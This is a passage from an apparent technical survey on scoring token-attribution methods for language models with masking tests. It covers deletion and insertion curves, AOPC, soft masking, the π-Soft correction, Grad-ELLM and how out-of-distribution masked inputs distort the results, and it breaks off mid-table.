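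A tester can also mask random subsets of the words and fit a function to the results. ContextCite does this with a linear function. Each random mask usually removes about half of the words, so it covers many pairs and larger groups at once. But if any one of five copies is enough to preserve the model's output, the loss appears only when all five are removed, which happens in one mask in 32. If removing all five causes a loss of 0.368, a linear fit to all possible masks gives each copy a weight of 0.023, compared with a Shapley value of 0.074. Pramanik and colleagues also criticize ContextCite's linear fit as sensitive to redundancy.

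SPEX adds weights for combinations. For two clues, the weight for the pair is

¼[L(∅) − L(A) − L(B) + L(A, B)],

or 0.092 if either suffices and −0.092 if the model needs both. Fitting a weight for every combination is feasible only up to about 20 inputs. Kang and colleagues assume that just a few combinations matter, and they choose the masks with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, so that they can find the large weights without trying every combination. They apply the method to inputs of up to about 1,000 words or sentences. In one question with 128 sentences of context, the top three-sentence combination consisted of exactly the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. If many combinations matter, the method can fail, as they acknowledge.

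For 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find combinations of up to five. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, Butler and colleagues found that when a large combination mattered, the smaller combinations inside it usually did too. Decision trees learn this kind of structure well, so they fit trees to the results of random masks and read the combinations off the trees. Across four datasets, the fitted function predicted the model's output on new random masks roughly 15% to 25% better than a linear fit. It also kept improving with more masks after the linear fit had stopped. The method still needs many runs, from 4,096 to 16,384 in their settings for a 256-word review.

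Scores for combinations of tokens can suggest explanations that scores for single tokens don't. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. Using SPEX, they found that the combination of these two words with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer, which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem.

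Butler and colleagues measure success on prompts with about half of the content masked. A function that predicts the output well on these prompts may be less accurate when only one or two words are missing, the case that most attributions are meant to explain.

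## From masking losses to a score for an attribution

A masking test produces a list of losses. To compare attribution methods, a tester has to turn that list into one number per method. The tester can remove tokens from the full prompt or restore them to an empty one, and can use just the order of the attribution scores or also their sizes. These choices can change which method scores best.

### Deletion curves

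In *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, Samek and colleagues (2016) tested heat maps of photographs by destroying small regions one at a time, starting with the region the heat map marked as most important. They recorded how fast the classifier's score fell. For text, the tester removes tokens from the highest-scored to the lowest and plots the output measure after each removal. This plot is called a deletion curve, and a good attribution should make it drop early.

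Suppose a tester can remove four tokens, W, X, Y and Z, from a prompt. Attribution A ranks them in that order, and attribution B ranks them Y, Z, W, X. The probability of the model's original answer changes as follows:

| Tokens removed | Order A | Order B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average drop from the starting value. For A it is (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.65 + 0.70)/4 = 0.6125, and for B it is (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.70)/4 = 0.3625. Some versions of the formula also count the starting point, where the drop is zero, and give 0.49 for A and 0.29 for B. Other testers report the area under the curve, for which lower is better. Joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 0.375 for A and 0.625 for B. A scores better under all three conventions, but scores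 from different conventions are not comparable.

Every removal order ends with the same tokens gone, so the end of the curve can't distinguish the two attributions. If the tester stops after two removals, the average drops are 0.55 for A and 0.075 for B, a much wider gap. The score also depends on the length of the prompt. When only one token affects the output, ranking it tenth instead of first lowers the score by 9% of the maximum in a 100-token prompt and by 90% in a 10-token prompt.

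A deletion curve depends only on the order of the scores, not their sizes. For example, VTRACE, a method by Yuan and colleagues, multiplies all image scores by one factor to put them on the same scale as text scores. Leaving out this step did not change the results when they deleted only image tokens, because the factor doesn't affect the order among those tokens. When they deleted image and text tokens together, leaving it out raised the area under the curve from 0.187 to 0.200.

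Walker and Ewetz also report magnitude aligned scoring (MAS), a variant that accounts for how well the sizes of the attribution scores match the changes in output. With Llama 3 8B on questions that require several facts, replacing one sentence at a time gives a better deletion area than ReAGent, so it orders the sentences slightly better. Its MAS is slightly worse (0.526 against 0.505, where lower is better) because its score sizes match the changes less closely. Both differences are small compared with the variation between examples.

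The sizes of the scores also matter in a check that Walker and Ewetz ran on maths problems with added sentences reading "Unrelated sentence." They computed the fraction of real sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the total score. On Qwen 3 8B, integrated gradients had the best result of five methods, 0.582, although its deletion area was the second worst. Replacing one sentence at a time had the worst result, 0.230, but the second-best deletion area. The check assumes that the model depends about equally on every real sentence, which may be false, so the deletion area is more direct evidence about the model.

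### Comparison with a random order

Removing tokens in any order eventually damages the output, so B's score of 0.3625 can look moderately good without a baseline to compare it with. Suppose that, averaged over all 24 possible orders, the probability of the answer is 0.71 after one removal, 0.53 after two, 0.36 after three and 0.20 after four. The average drop for a random order is then 0.45, so B does worse than chance.

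The random baseline varies by task. When Jantsch and colleagues zeroed random tokens, the correct token lost most of its probability on short factual prompts but kept most of it on film reviews. A tester therefore needs a random baseline for each dataset, with the same model and removal operator, and should average it over several random orders. Beating this baseline is only a minimum requirement, because an attribution could do so by giving low scores to punctuation and words such as "of", without identifying which of the other words the model used.

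### Putting tokens back

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) paired the deletion curve with an insertion curve in the paper that introduced RISE, an image method. (Sengupta and colleagues' RISE, which discounts repeated text, is unrelated.) An insertion test starts with everything masked and restores the highest-scored tokens first. If the attribution is good, the probability of the answer should rise early, so a larger area under the curve is better.

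For a random order, the insertion and deletion areas are equal on average. Deleting a random 30% of the tokens leaves a random 70% of the prompt, as does restoring a random 70%, and the same holds at every other point on the curves. The insertion area minus the deletion area therefore equals the combined improvement over a random order on the two tests. Readers can calculate this difference even if a paper reports no random baseline, provided that both tests use the same operator and output measure.

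Yuan and colleagues report both areas on six sets of questions about images. When image and text tokens are ranked together on MMStar, one of the six sets, VTRACE has an insertion area of 0.581 and a deletion area of 0.180, a difference of 0.401. ReAGent's areas are 0.371 and 0.325, a difference of 0.046, which is barely better than chance. Across the six sets, VTRACE's average insertion area is 7.1% higher than the best earlier method's, and its average deletion area is 18.0% lower.

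These tests keep the model's original response fixed and measure the geometric mean of its token probabilities,

(p₁p₂…pₙ)^(1/n).

Unlike the probability of the whole response, this mean doesn't shrink towards zero as the response gets longer. But it dilutes a change that affects only one token. If a response has 100 tokens with probabilities of 0.9, and masking lowers one of them to 0.0001, the mean falls only to 0.82. If that token is the final answer, the curve drops only slightly even though the result has changed completely.

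Because the curves are based on the model's own response, they also work when the response is wrong. For VTRACE with image and text together, the deletion area was 0.171 when the model answered correctly and 0.176 when it didn't.

Huang and Chan ran both tests on three classification tasks and measured how often the predicted label changed. With this measure, a good attribution has a large deletion area and a small insertion area. Random orders behaved roughly as expected, with average areas of 0.231 for deletion and 0.213 for insertion on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

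On film reviews, integrated gradients does worse than a random order on the deletion test and better on the insertion test. Its deletion area is 0.169, against 0.177 for random, so removing its top-scored tokens changes the label slightly less often than removing random ones. Its insertion area is 0.128, against 0.172 for random, so its top-scored tokens restore the label sooner than random ones do. With only the deletion test, a tester would conclude that the method had found no important tokens. Repetition in the reviews could explain both results. A few strongly worded phrases can be enough for a model to recognise a negative review, but removing them leaves plenty of other negative phrases.

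### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues (2020) measured the same two properties without a full curve in *ERASER*, a benchmark for rationales, which are extracts from a text that are supposed to justify a model's answer. If p(x) is the probability of the model's answer given the full text x, and r is the extract, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r),

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone).

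High comprehensiveness is good because it means removing the extract damages the prediction. Low sufficiency is good under this formula because it means the extract alone preserves the prediction. Many later papers reverse the sufficiency scale so that higher is better for both.

In the example with four tokens, suppose the extract is the top two. For A, removing W and X lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, while removing the other two instead lowers it only to 0.80. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.10. For B, the two values are swapped.

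An attribution scores every token rather than selecting a single extract, so DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. Four of these five sets contain at most a fifth of the tokens, so the average depends mostly on the highest-scored ones. A full deletion curve with equal steps gives the bottom half of the ranking as much weight as the top half.

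The two measures disagree most clearly when pieces of evidence depend on each other. Suppose an attribution gives all its weight to one of two clues. If either clue is enough for the prediction, removing the chosen one has no effect, so comprehensiveness is zero, but keeping only that clue preserves the whole prediction. If the model needs both clues, removing the chosen one does as much damage as removing both, but keeping only that clue preserves nothing. The attribution is incomplete in both cases, and each measure fails to detect this in one of them, so testers need to report both measures.

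### Comparing different models

A higher AOPC on one model than on another doesn't show that the attribution is more faithful to the first. Suppose a second model gives its answer a probability of 0.60 on the full prompt and never less than 0.50 on a masked one. No attribution, however faithful, can have an average drop above 0.10 on that model. On the model in the earlier example, even attribution B has an average drop of 0.3625.

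Edin and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Normalized AOPC*. They rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could achieve for that model and input:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest)/(highest − lowest).

In the example, A is the best possible order. Suppose the worst order is Y, Z, X, W, and it leaves probabilities of 0.85, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.20, for an average drop of 0.275. The normalized scores are then 1 for A, 0.26 for B and about 0.52 for a random order. The tester still needs to report the random order's normalized score, because it is not zero and varies between inputs. Finding the exact limits requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n tokens, so for a long prompt the tester has to approximate them by searching for very good and very bad orders.

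Without such a step, differences between models are easy to misread. In Walker and Ewetz's results for multi-fact questions, each of the five ordinary attribution methods has a lower deletion area on Qwen 3 8B (0.249 to 0.395) than on Llama 3 8B (0.332 to 0.474). A plausible explanation is that Qwen's original answer becomes improbable sooner whichever sentences the test replaces. Their main results don't include a random order, which would have helped to check this.

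### Correlating scores with losses

A tester can also mask each token separately and correlate the measured losses with the attribution scores. In the example, suppose removing W, X, Y and Z individually lowers the probability by 0.50, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05, respectively. If attribution A gives the tokens scores of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the Pearson correlation is 0.99. If B gives them 0.20, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.30, the correlation is −0.45.

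This measure uses the sizes of the scores and checks the low-scored tokens as well as the high-scored ones. But a single decisive token can dominate a Pearson correlation, so an attribution that finds it may score well even if its other scores are meaningless. A rank correlation avoids that and gives the same result for any two loss measures that put the tokens in the same order. In a long prompt, however, most tokens have losses close to zero and their order is largely noise, so even a very good attribution may have a low rank correlation. Both correlations also miss repeated evidence because they rely on single removals.

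Shilpika and colleagues plotted their scores alongside measured changes rather than relying on a single coefficient. For each prompt token, they listed the most plausible replacements, which together held 90% of the probability. They put each replacement into the prompt, generated a response and recorded whether it exactly matched the original response. Replacing tokens with scores far from zero, positive or negative, led to more varied responses and fewer exact matches.

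The pattern supports the scores, but part of it is automatic. Tokens with scores near zero usually had few plausible replacements, which limits how many different responses there can be. If the original token is the only plausible choice and the model generates without randomness, every response will match. The scores also come from averaging over plausible replacements, so the check uses nearly the same removal operator as the method.

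### Soft masking

Deletion tests use only the order of the scores, so they ignore how far apart two neighboring scores are, such as 0.9 and 0.5. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), Zhao and Aletras proposed soft masking, which uses each score as a probability. Zhao and Shan adapted the test to generative models in the 2024 paper that introduced ReAGent. Both teams also aimed to make masked inputs more like ordinary ones.

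As Huang and Chan describe the procedure, every token i has a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 and an embedding xᵢ. The tester draws a random number eᵢ that is 1 with probability sᵢ and 0 otherwise, and replaces the embedding with

x′ᵢ = eᵢxᵢ.

Suppose the scores for "The capital of France is" are 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. They sum to 2.2, so a masked prompt keeps 2.2 of the five tokens on average. It keeps "France" 90% of the time, and "capital" and "France" together 63% of the time. To test comprehensiveness, the tester instead removes each token with probability sᵢ. Each draw still zeroes whole embeddings, so a masked prompt can look just as strange as in an ordinary deletion test.

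The output measure is the Hellinger distance between the model's output distributions on the full and masked prompts. Let Δ(keep) be the distance when the tester keeps tokens with probabilities sᵢ, Δ(remove) the distance when the tester removes them with those probabilities, and Δ₀ the distance when every embedding is zero. Normalized soft sufficiency and normalized soft comprehensiveness are

Soft-NS = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ(keep))/Δ₀,

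Soft-NC = Δ(remove)/Δ₀.

Higher is better for both Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Soft-NS lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 when the kept tokens preserve the output exactly, and 0 when the output changes at least as much as it does with all the embeddings zeroed. Soft-NC also has a minimum of 0, but its upper limit is 1/Δ₀, because the Hellinger distance can't exceed 1. If Δ₀ is 0.4, Soft-NC can reach 2.5. If zeroing all the embeddings leaves the output unchanged, both scores are undefined.

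Scores above 1 can easily arise for questions with two possible answers. Suppose the model answers "true" with a probability of 0.8 on the full prompt, 0.6 when every embedding is zero and 0.2 when some tokens are missing. The distance from the full-prompt output is 0.16 for the zeroed prompt and 0.45 for the partly masked one, which gives a Soft-NC of 2.9. This may explain the scores well above 1 on BoolQ that distorted Huang and Chan's averages. Averaging the ratios lets the inputs with the smallest Δ₀ dominate. Dividing the average of Δ(remove) by the average of Δ₀ would reduce this problem.

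The lower limit on Soft-NS can also raise its average. Suppose half of the random masks give a distance of 0.5Δ₀ and half give 1.5Δ₀. Their scores would be 0.5 and −0.5 without the limit, averaging zero, but the limit raises the second score to zero and the average to 0.25. Random variation between masks can therefore give an uninformative attribution a positive score, which is another reason to run random attribution scores through the same test.

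### How many tokens a method keeps

An attribution that gives every token a score of 1 contains no information about which tokens matter, but it has a perfect Soft-NS of 1 because that test keeps the whole prompt. Its Soft-NC is also 1 because that test removes the whole prompt. Raising the token scores keeps more tokens in the first test and removes more in the second, which can improve both results whether or not the attribution has identified the right tokens.

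Huang and Chan point out this bias. In an earlier version of their paper, they report the expected number of words kept in IMDb film reviews, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For Soft-NC, this is the expected number of words removed.

| Method | Words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
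| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random scores have a higher Soft-NS than every method except Grad-ELLM, which is Huang and Chan's own. This is probably because random scores keep more than four times as many words as integrated gradients. Grad-ELLM keeps about three times as many words as saliency, so its first place is also hard to interpret.

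The Soft-NC column doesn't follow the pattern. Random scores remove the most words but have a lower Soft-NC than saliency, which removes about a quarter as many. The figures therefore support the objection well for Soft-NS, but for Soft-NC the objection depends mainly on the formula.

### The π-Soft correction

Huang and Chan correct the bias by making every method keep the same expected share of the tokens, π. They raise each score to a power α and choose α for each attribution so that the new scores average π:

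(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of tokens. A power above 1 lowers scores between 0 and 1, and a power below 1 raises them. The equation has no simple formula for α, so they solve it numerically, by repeatedly halving the range in which α must lie. They then use the transformed scores as the masking probabilities.

Suppose one method gives four tokens scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and another gives them the squares, 0.81, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.16. The original test keeps 2.4 tokens on average for the first method and about 1.6 for the second, although both rank the tokens in the same order. With π = 0.5, α is about 1.41 for the first method and half that for the second. Both methods then give the same probabilities, about 0.86, 0.49, 0.38 and 0.27, and keep two tokens on average.

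Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the areas under the resulting curves, called π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. A high π-Soft-NS at small values of π means that a few tokens are enough to preserve the output. Every method has the same scores when all the tokens are kept or all are removed, because the attribution then has no effect on the input.

The correction equalizes the expected number of tokens, but the result still depends on how a method scales its scores. If the first method in the example halved all its scores to 0.45, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2, the corrected probabilities would be about 0.64, 0.51, 0.46 and 0.40. These are much closer together, so the masks would distinguish less between the tokens, although the relative scores had not changed.

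Scores of exactly zero are another problem, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. If a method gives 60% of the tokens a score of zero, the average can't exceed 0.4. To get a higher average, the tester must replace the zeros with small positive numbers, and the choice of numbers affects the masks.

### Grad-ELLM

Grad-ELLM estimates how much each input token contributes to the logit of the next output token through the attention layers. In each layer, it computes the gradient of the logit with respect to each component c of the attention output at the last position, and uses the gradient as a weight w_c. The score of token i in the layer is

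Hᵢ = max(0, Σ_c w_c λᵢ vᵢ_c),

where vᵢ is the token's value vector and λᵢ is its attention weight. The method adds up the scores from several layers and rescales the total. Taking the maximum with zero discards contributions that lower the logit, so the scores can't identify tokens that work against the output.

For λᵢ, Grad-ELLM replaces the usual attention weights with similarity scores rescaled linearly between 0 and 1. Suppose four tokens have similarity scores of 10, 8, 5 and 0 with the last position. Ordinary attention gives them weights of about 0.88, 0.12, 0.006 and nearly zero, while Grad-ELLM gives them 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. Tokens with almost no attention weight can therefore get substantial scores. This spreads the attribution over more of the text and helps explain why the method keeps 62 words in the uncorrected test.

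Huang and Chan say that such dense scores put Grad-ELLM at a disadvantage in deletion and insertion tests, because a little noise can swap tokens with similar scores. In their tests on Llama, ordinary weights did better than the looser ones, with average areas of 0.284 against 0.269 for deletion and 0.158 against 0.175 for insertion. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the two versions were nearly equal, so their explanation fits Llama better than Mistral.

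### Results after the correction

The revised paper gives the following areas, averaged over five datasets. The columns for the two smaller models show results with fixed routing, in which the model reuses the attention weights from the full prompt. Input×Gradient multiplies each embedding by its gradient.

| Method | Llama 8B, π-Soft-NS | Llama 8B, π-Soft-NC | Mistral 7B, π-Soft-NS | Mistral 7B, π-Soft-NC | Llama 70B, π-Soft-NS | Llama 70B, π-Soft-NC |
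|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.569 | 0.516 | 0.542 | 0.609 | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.584 | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.609 | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.582 | 0.523 | 0.551 | 0.611 | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.571 | 0.511 | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Saliency | 0.575 | 0.516 | 0.553 | 0.644 | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.574 | 0.532 | 0.533 | 0.609 | 0.593 | 0.378 |
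| ReAGent | 0.506 | 0.443 | 0.487 | 0.622 | – | – |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.566 | 0.500 | 0.527 | 0.664 | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Random scores | 0.482 | 0.466 | 0.476 | 0.602 | 0.510 | 0.377 |

On π-Soft-NS, every method beats random scores on all three models. On π-Soft-NC, however, ReAGent falls below random on the smaller Llama, integrated gradients falls slightly below it on Mistral, and DeepLIFT, Input×Gradient and integrated gradients all fall below it on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. On BoolQ, only Grad-ELLM beats random scores for the larger Llama. Huang and Chan argue that because random scores perform poorly, the corrected measures don't simply favour dense attributions. That holds for π-Soft-NS, but on π-Soft-NC random scores rank fifth out of eight for the larger Llama.

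Grad-ELLM's lead on that model is also slim. It averages 0.420 on π-Soft-NC against 0.416 for raw attention, which does better on three of the five datasets. Grad-ELLM comes fifth on π-Soft-NS.

Grad-ELLM's first place for π-Soft-NC on Mistral depends on one dataset, SST2, which consists of short statements of opinion. Three values on SST2 exceed 1: ReAGent's (1.262), Grad-ELLM's (1.076) and that of random scores (1.031). On average over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM ranks sixth, and only ReAGent scores below random.

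Random scores did far better in the earlier version of the paper, which used recomputed attention and only three random masks at each level. On the smaller Llama, they averaged 0.379 on π-Soft-NS, ahead of all seven existing methods and behind only Grad-ELLM, at 0.401. On Mistral, they came first on π-Soft-NC with 0.548, and Grad-ELLM came second with 0.491. Unequal numbers of kept words can't explain these results, because the correction had removed that difference.

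In that version, Huang and Chan suggested that Mistral spreads its reliance over more of the context, partly because of grouped-query attention, a design in which several attention heads share keys and values. Llama 3.1 also uses grouped-query attention, so it can't explain a difference between the models. Using only three masks is also an unlikely cause, since the averages cover thousands of reviews. Some other detail of the procedure probably matters, and until someone identifies it, a small lead on these measures is weak evidence that a method is better.

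Huang and Chan acknowledge several limits. No method dominates on π-Soft-NS. Grad-ELLM's dense heat maps can overload a reader who needs only a few key words, although keeping just the top-scored tokens would help. Grad-ELLM also needs gradients and attention weights, so it works only on models whose internals are available. The experiments measure only faithfulness, so it remains open whether people find dense or sparse heat maps easier to understand.

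## How masked inputs mislead the test

Deleting "France" from "The capital of France is" leaves the sequence "of is", which is probably rare in the model's training data. Researchers call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution. A large masking loss may mean that the token mattered or that the masked input was out-of-distribution, and the loss alone doesn't show which.

### What training leaves undecided

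Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in 2019. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think it needs a stronger argument. They point out that when a single trained model's confidence drops, there is no doubt that replacing the tokens caused the drop. A model trained on such inputs might have behaved differently, but it would be a different model.

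Their own argument starts from the premise that people expect an attribution to reflect how the model learned, from its training data, to treat words as evidence for or against an answer. People don't expect it to depend on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, or on the designer's settings. These factors influence every prediction somewhat, but they have much more influence on inputs that the training data don't cover. Attributions and test scores that rely on such inputs are therefore "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

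Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, so every word's masking loss depends on the model's prediction for that input. But the input never occurs in the dictionary, so the model can't learn from the data what to predict for it.

The consequence for the KL loss is easy to calculate. Suppose that half of the words are positive and half negative, and that the model gives the right label a probability of 0.95 every time. Three training runs could agree on every word and still disagree about the lone mask:

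| Probability of "positive" for the mask | Loss for a positive word (nats) | Loss for a negative word (nats) | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.99 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.99 | 0.02 | 1.01 |

The average KL loss is the information the word carries plus the mismatch term, D(M‖Q). The information is 0.49 nats in all three runs because the models treat real words identically. The mismatch term is zero in the first run and 0.51 nats in the other two, though nothing in the data produces it. In the second run, negative words appear about 120 times as important as positive ones, and in the third run the reverse is true. These runs are an extreme case, since in a longer prompt the remaining words still constrain the prediction.

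To test how strange different removal operators make the input, Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT models and ten RoBERTa models (a BERT variant trained longer and with retuned settings) on each of two classification tasks. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens with five operators and compared the remaining accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or blocked attention. On film-review sentences, zeroing the embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than masking did. The removed words were the same, so the extra loss must come from the operator.

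Accuracy was often more than 10 points lower with averaging over plausible fillers than with the best operator, even though averaging ought to produce the most natural inputs. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar an input is to the model, because a natural-looking filler can also point to the wrong label. But when Hase and colleagues included masked inputs in training, accuracy on such inputs rose by up to 22.9 points and the differences between operators almost disappeared, so unfamiliarity probably explains much of the original loss of accuracy.

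*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a set of changes to the input and the model was trained on changes of that kind. An ordinary decoder-only model isn't trained on masked inputs, so masking can't establish faithfulness under this definition, however well the scores match the effects of masking.

### Confident answers to fragments

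Unfamiliar inputs can also make a loss too small. Feng, Wallace and colleagues showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) with a procedure called input reduction. They repeatedly removed the least important word from an input and recalculated the importance of the rest, for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. They searched over several removal orders to help find the shortest possible remainder.

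In one example, a model reads a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla and answers the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When reduction leaves only the word "did" from the question, the model gives the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. A sufficiency test would give "did" a score of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the usual ideal of zero.

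Feng and colleagues ran the procedure on three tasks: answering questions about a passage, answering questions about a picture, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average remainder was between 1.5 and 2.3 words long. The models' confidence fell slightly on two of the tasks and rose on the picture questions. When people saw only the remainders, their score on the passage questions fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on the picture questions fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. People shown a remainder next to the same number of randomly chosen words had no clear preference between them.

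One reduction path shows how this affects a deletion curve. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the passage names the practice grounds of both teams. Removing "Broncos" first makes it impossible to tell which team the question means, but the model's confidence stays near 0.9. It is still near 0.9 when the question has been reduced to "Where did practice Super?", and it drops to about 0.4 or 0.5 only when "Where" is removed too. A test that removed words in this order would attribute nearly all the lost confidence to "Where".

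Feng and colleagues accept the attribution method's low ranking of "Broncos", because the model did ignore the word. The later steps are harder to interpret. The researchers say the model was highly confident because its training never required it to be unsure about nonsense. The heat maps were also unstable. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important in one step, after the removal of one supposedly unimportant word.

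Two features of the experiment make the problem look worse than it would in an ordinary masking test. Feng and colleagues searched for fragments that keep the prediction, whereas a tester removes tokens according to their attribution scores. They also left the passage or picture intact, and a passage may suggest one answer even when little of the question remains.

Hase and colleagues' results suggest that BERT has a similar weakness. On the sentence-pair task, they used a random search to find the best words to keep, and the resulting subsets raised the model's confidence by an average of 1.5 percentage points over the full text. For models that had also trained on masked inputs, the best subsets lowered confidence by 15.4 points. A test on the ordinary model therefore gives higher scores to extracts that exploit how it reacts to fragments.

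### Equal accuracy, unequal scores

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, studied the use of masking scores to compare models. They used integrated gradients to rank the tokens of each text for BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four tasks. They then replaced the tokens one by one with the unknown-word token until the predicted label changed. Their fidelity score is 100% minus the average share of tokens replaced, so a higher score is supposed to be better.

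| BERT / RoBERTa | Film reviews | Wikipedia comments | Civil Comments | Climate tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (macro F1) | 91.0 / 92.0 | 90.3 / 90.7 | 83.6 / 83.0 | 65.0 / 74.6 |
| Fidelity | 49.1 / 45.5 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 67.8 / 72.2 |
| Label never changes (% of texts) | 35.0 / 35.5 | 9.0 / 86.0 | 88.0 / 94.0 | 5.5 / 14.0 |

BERT and RoBERTa are almost equally accurate at classifying the Wikipedia comments as toxic or not, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. The gap arises because RoBERTa kept its label for 86% of the texts even when every token was removed (last row), and the formula gives each of those texts the worst possible score. About 91% of the comments are harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment doesn't make it toxic, so the score penalises RoBERTa for what is arguably the more sensible behaviour.

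The curve does not always fall steadily as more words are masked. For the film-review excerpt "The beautiful images and solemn words", the probability of "positive" is 99.1%. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowers it to 71.7%, but masking two of the remaining words raises it to 94.8%. Averaging the drops over the whole curve would include this recovery, although the recovery doesn't show whether the ranking was right.

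Crothers and colleagues also measured how far masking shifts the models' internal representations of texts. They averaged each text's vectors from the second-last layer and compared the results with those for unmasked texts. The distance grew with every step of masking. In film-review sentences, which average about 12 tokens, masking two tokens put the text well outside the cluster of unmasked ones. They infer that this shift may eventually change the label. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because removing a strongly worded phrase should move the vectors even in a model that handles gaps perfectly.

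Changes in training that have little to do with interpretability also changed the fidelity scores. Crothers and colleagues retrained the classifiers on a mixture of ordinary texts and texts altered to fool them. BERT's fidelity on ordinary Civil Comments rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on the type of alteration, but barely changed on film reviews. They also cite a 2021 study by Zafar and colleagues in which models with the same architecture and similar accuracy, but different initial weights, got very different fidelity scores.

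They advise against comparing models this way and recommend describing the quantity as "sensitivity to iterative masking". They still accept masking scores for comparing explanations of a single model. That is safer because every method is then tested on the same function, but different methods remove different tokens and so produce different strange inputs.

### A network with a known right answer

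To see whether this changes the ranking of methods on one model, a tester needs to know the correct attribution. Training a network on artificial data isn't enough, because the network may reach perfect accuracy using only some of the clues planted in the data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore set the weights of an image network by hand in *AttributionLab*.

The network receives a picture with patches of several colours on a plain background and names the colour that covers the most pixels. One part detects a chosen set of colours, and another counts the pixels of each. Every pixel in a patch matters equally, so the right attribution is known exactly. Zhang and colleagues built two versions. In the first, colours outside the chosen set have no effect. In the second, they activate extra channels with random connections to the counting part, which imitates a trained network's unpredictable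 response to unfamiliar input.

Researchers ranked attribution methods by how well they matched the correct attributions, then ranked them again with three removal tests. One of these tests, Sensitivity-N, removes random groups of pixels and checks whether the change in output matches the group's total attribution score. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ranking and the ranking based on the correct attributions.

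| Response to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The unpredictable response made all three tests worse and left the insertion ranking unrelated to the truth. An insertion test starts from a fully masked input, so most of its measurements come from very strange pictures. The sizes of these effects depend on how strongly Zhang and colleagues connected the extra channels, and a real network might react more or less strongly. The first row also shows that unfamiliar input is just part of the problem, since insertion reaches only 0.42 without it.

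Even a slightly wrong filler changed the result. Integrated gradients met Zhang and colleagues' standard for agreement with the truth when its baseline was the image's background colour, which has a value of 20 in each of the red, green and blue channels, but failed when the baseline was pure black. A prompt has no equivalent background to use as filler.

### Measuring strangeness in decoder-only models

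Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often masked text looks unfamiliar to a model that predicts the next token. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model. One was fine-tuned to classify film-review sentences, and the other was trained to follow instructions.

They computed how improbable 200 original sentences were under each model and set a threshold that only the most improbable 1% exceeded. They then removed the 10% to 50% of tokens with the highest attribution scores and counted how many altered sentences exceeded the threshold. The ranges below cover three attribution methods.

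| Removal operator | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
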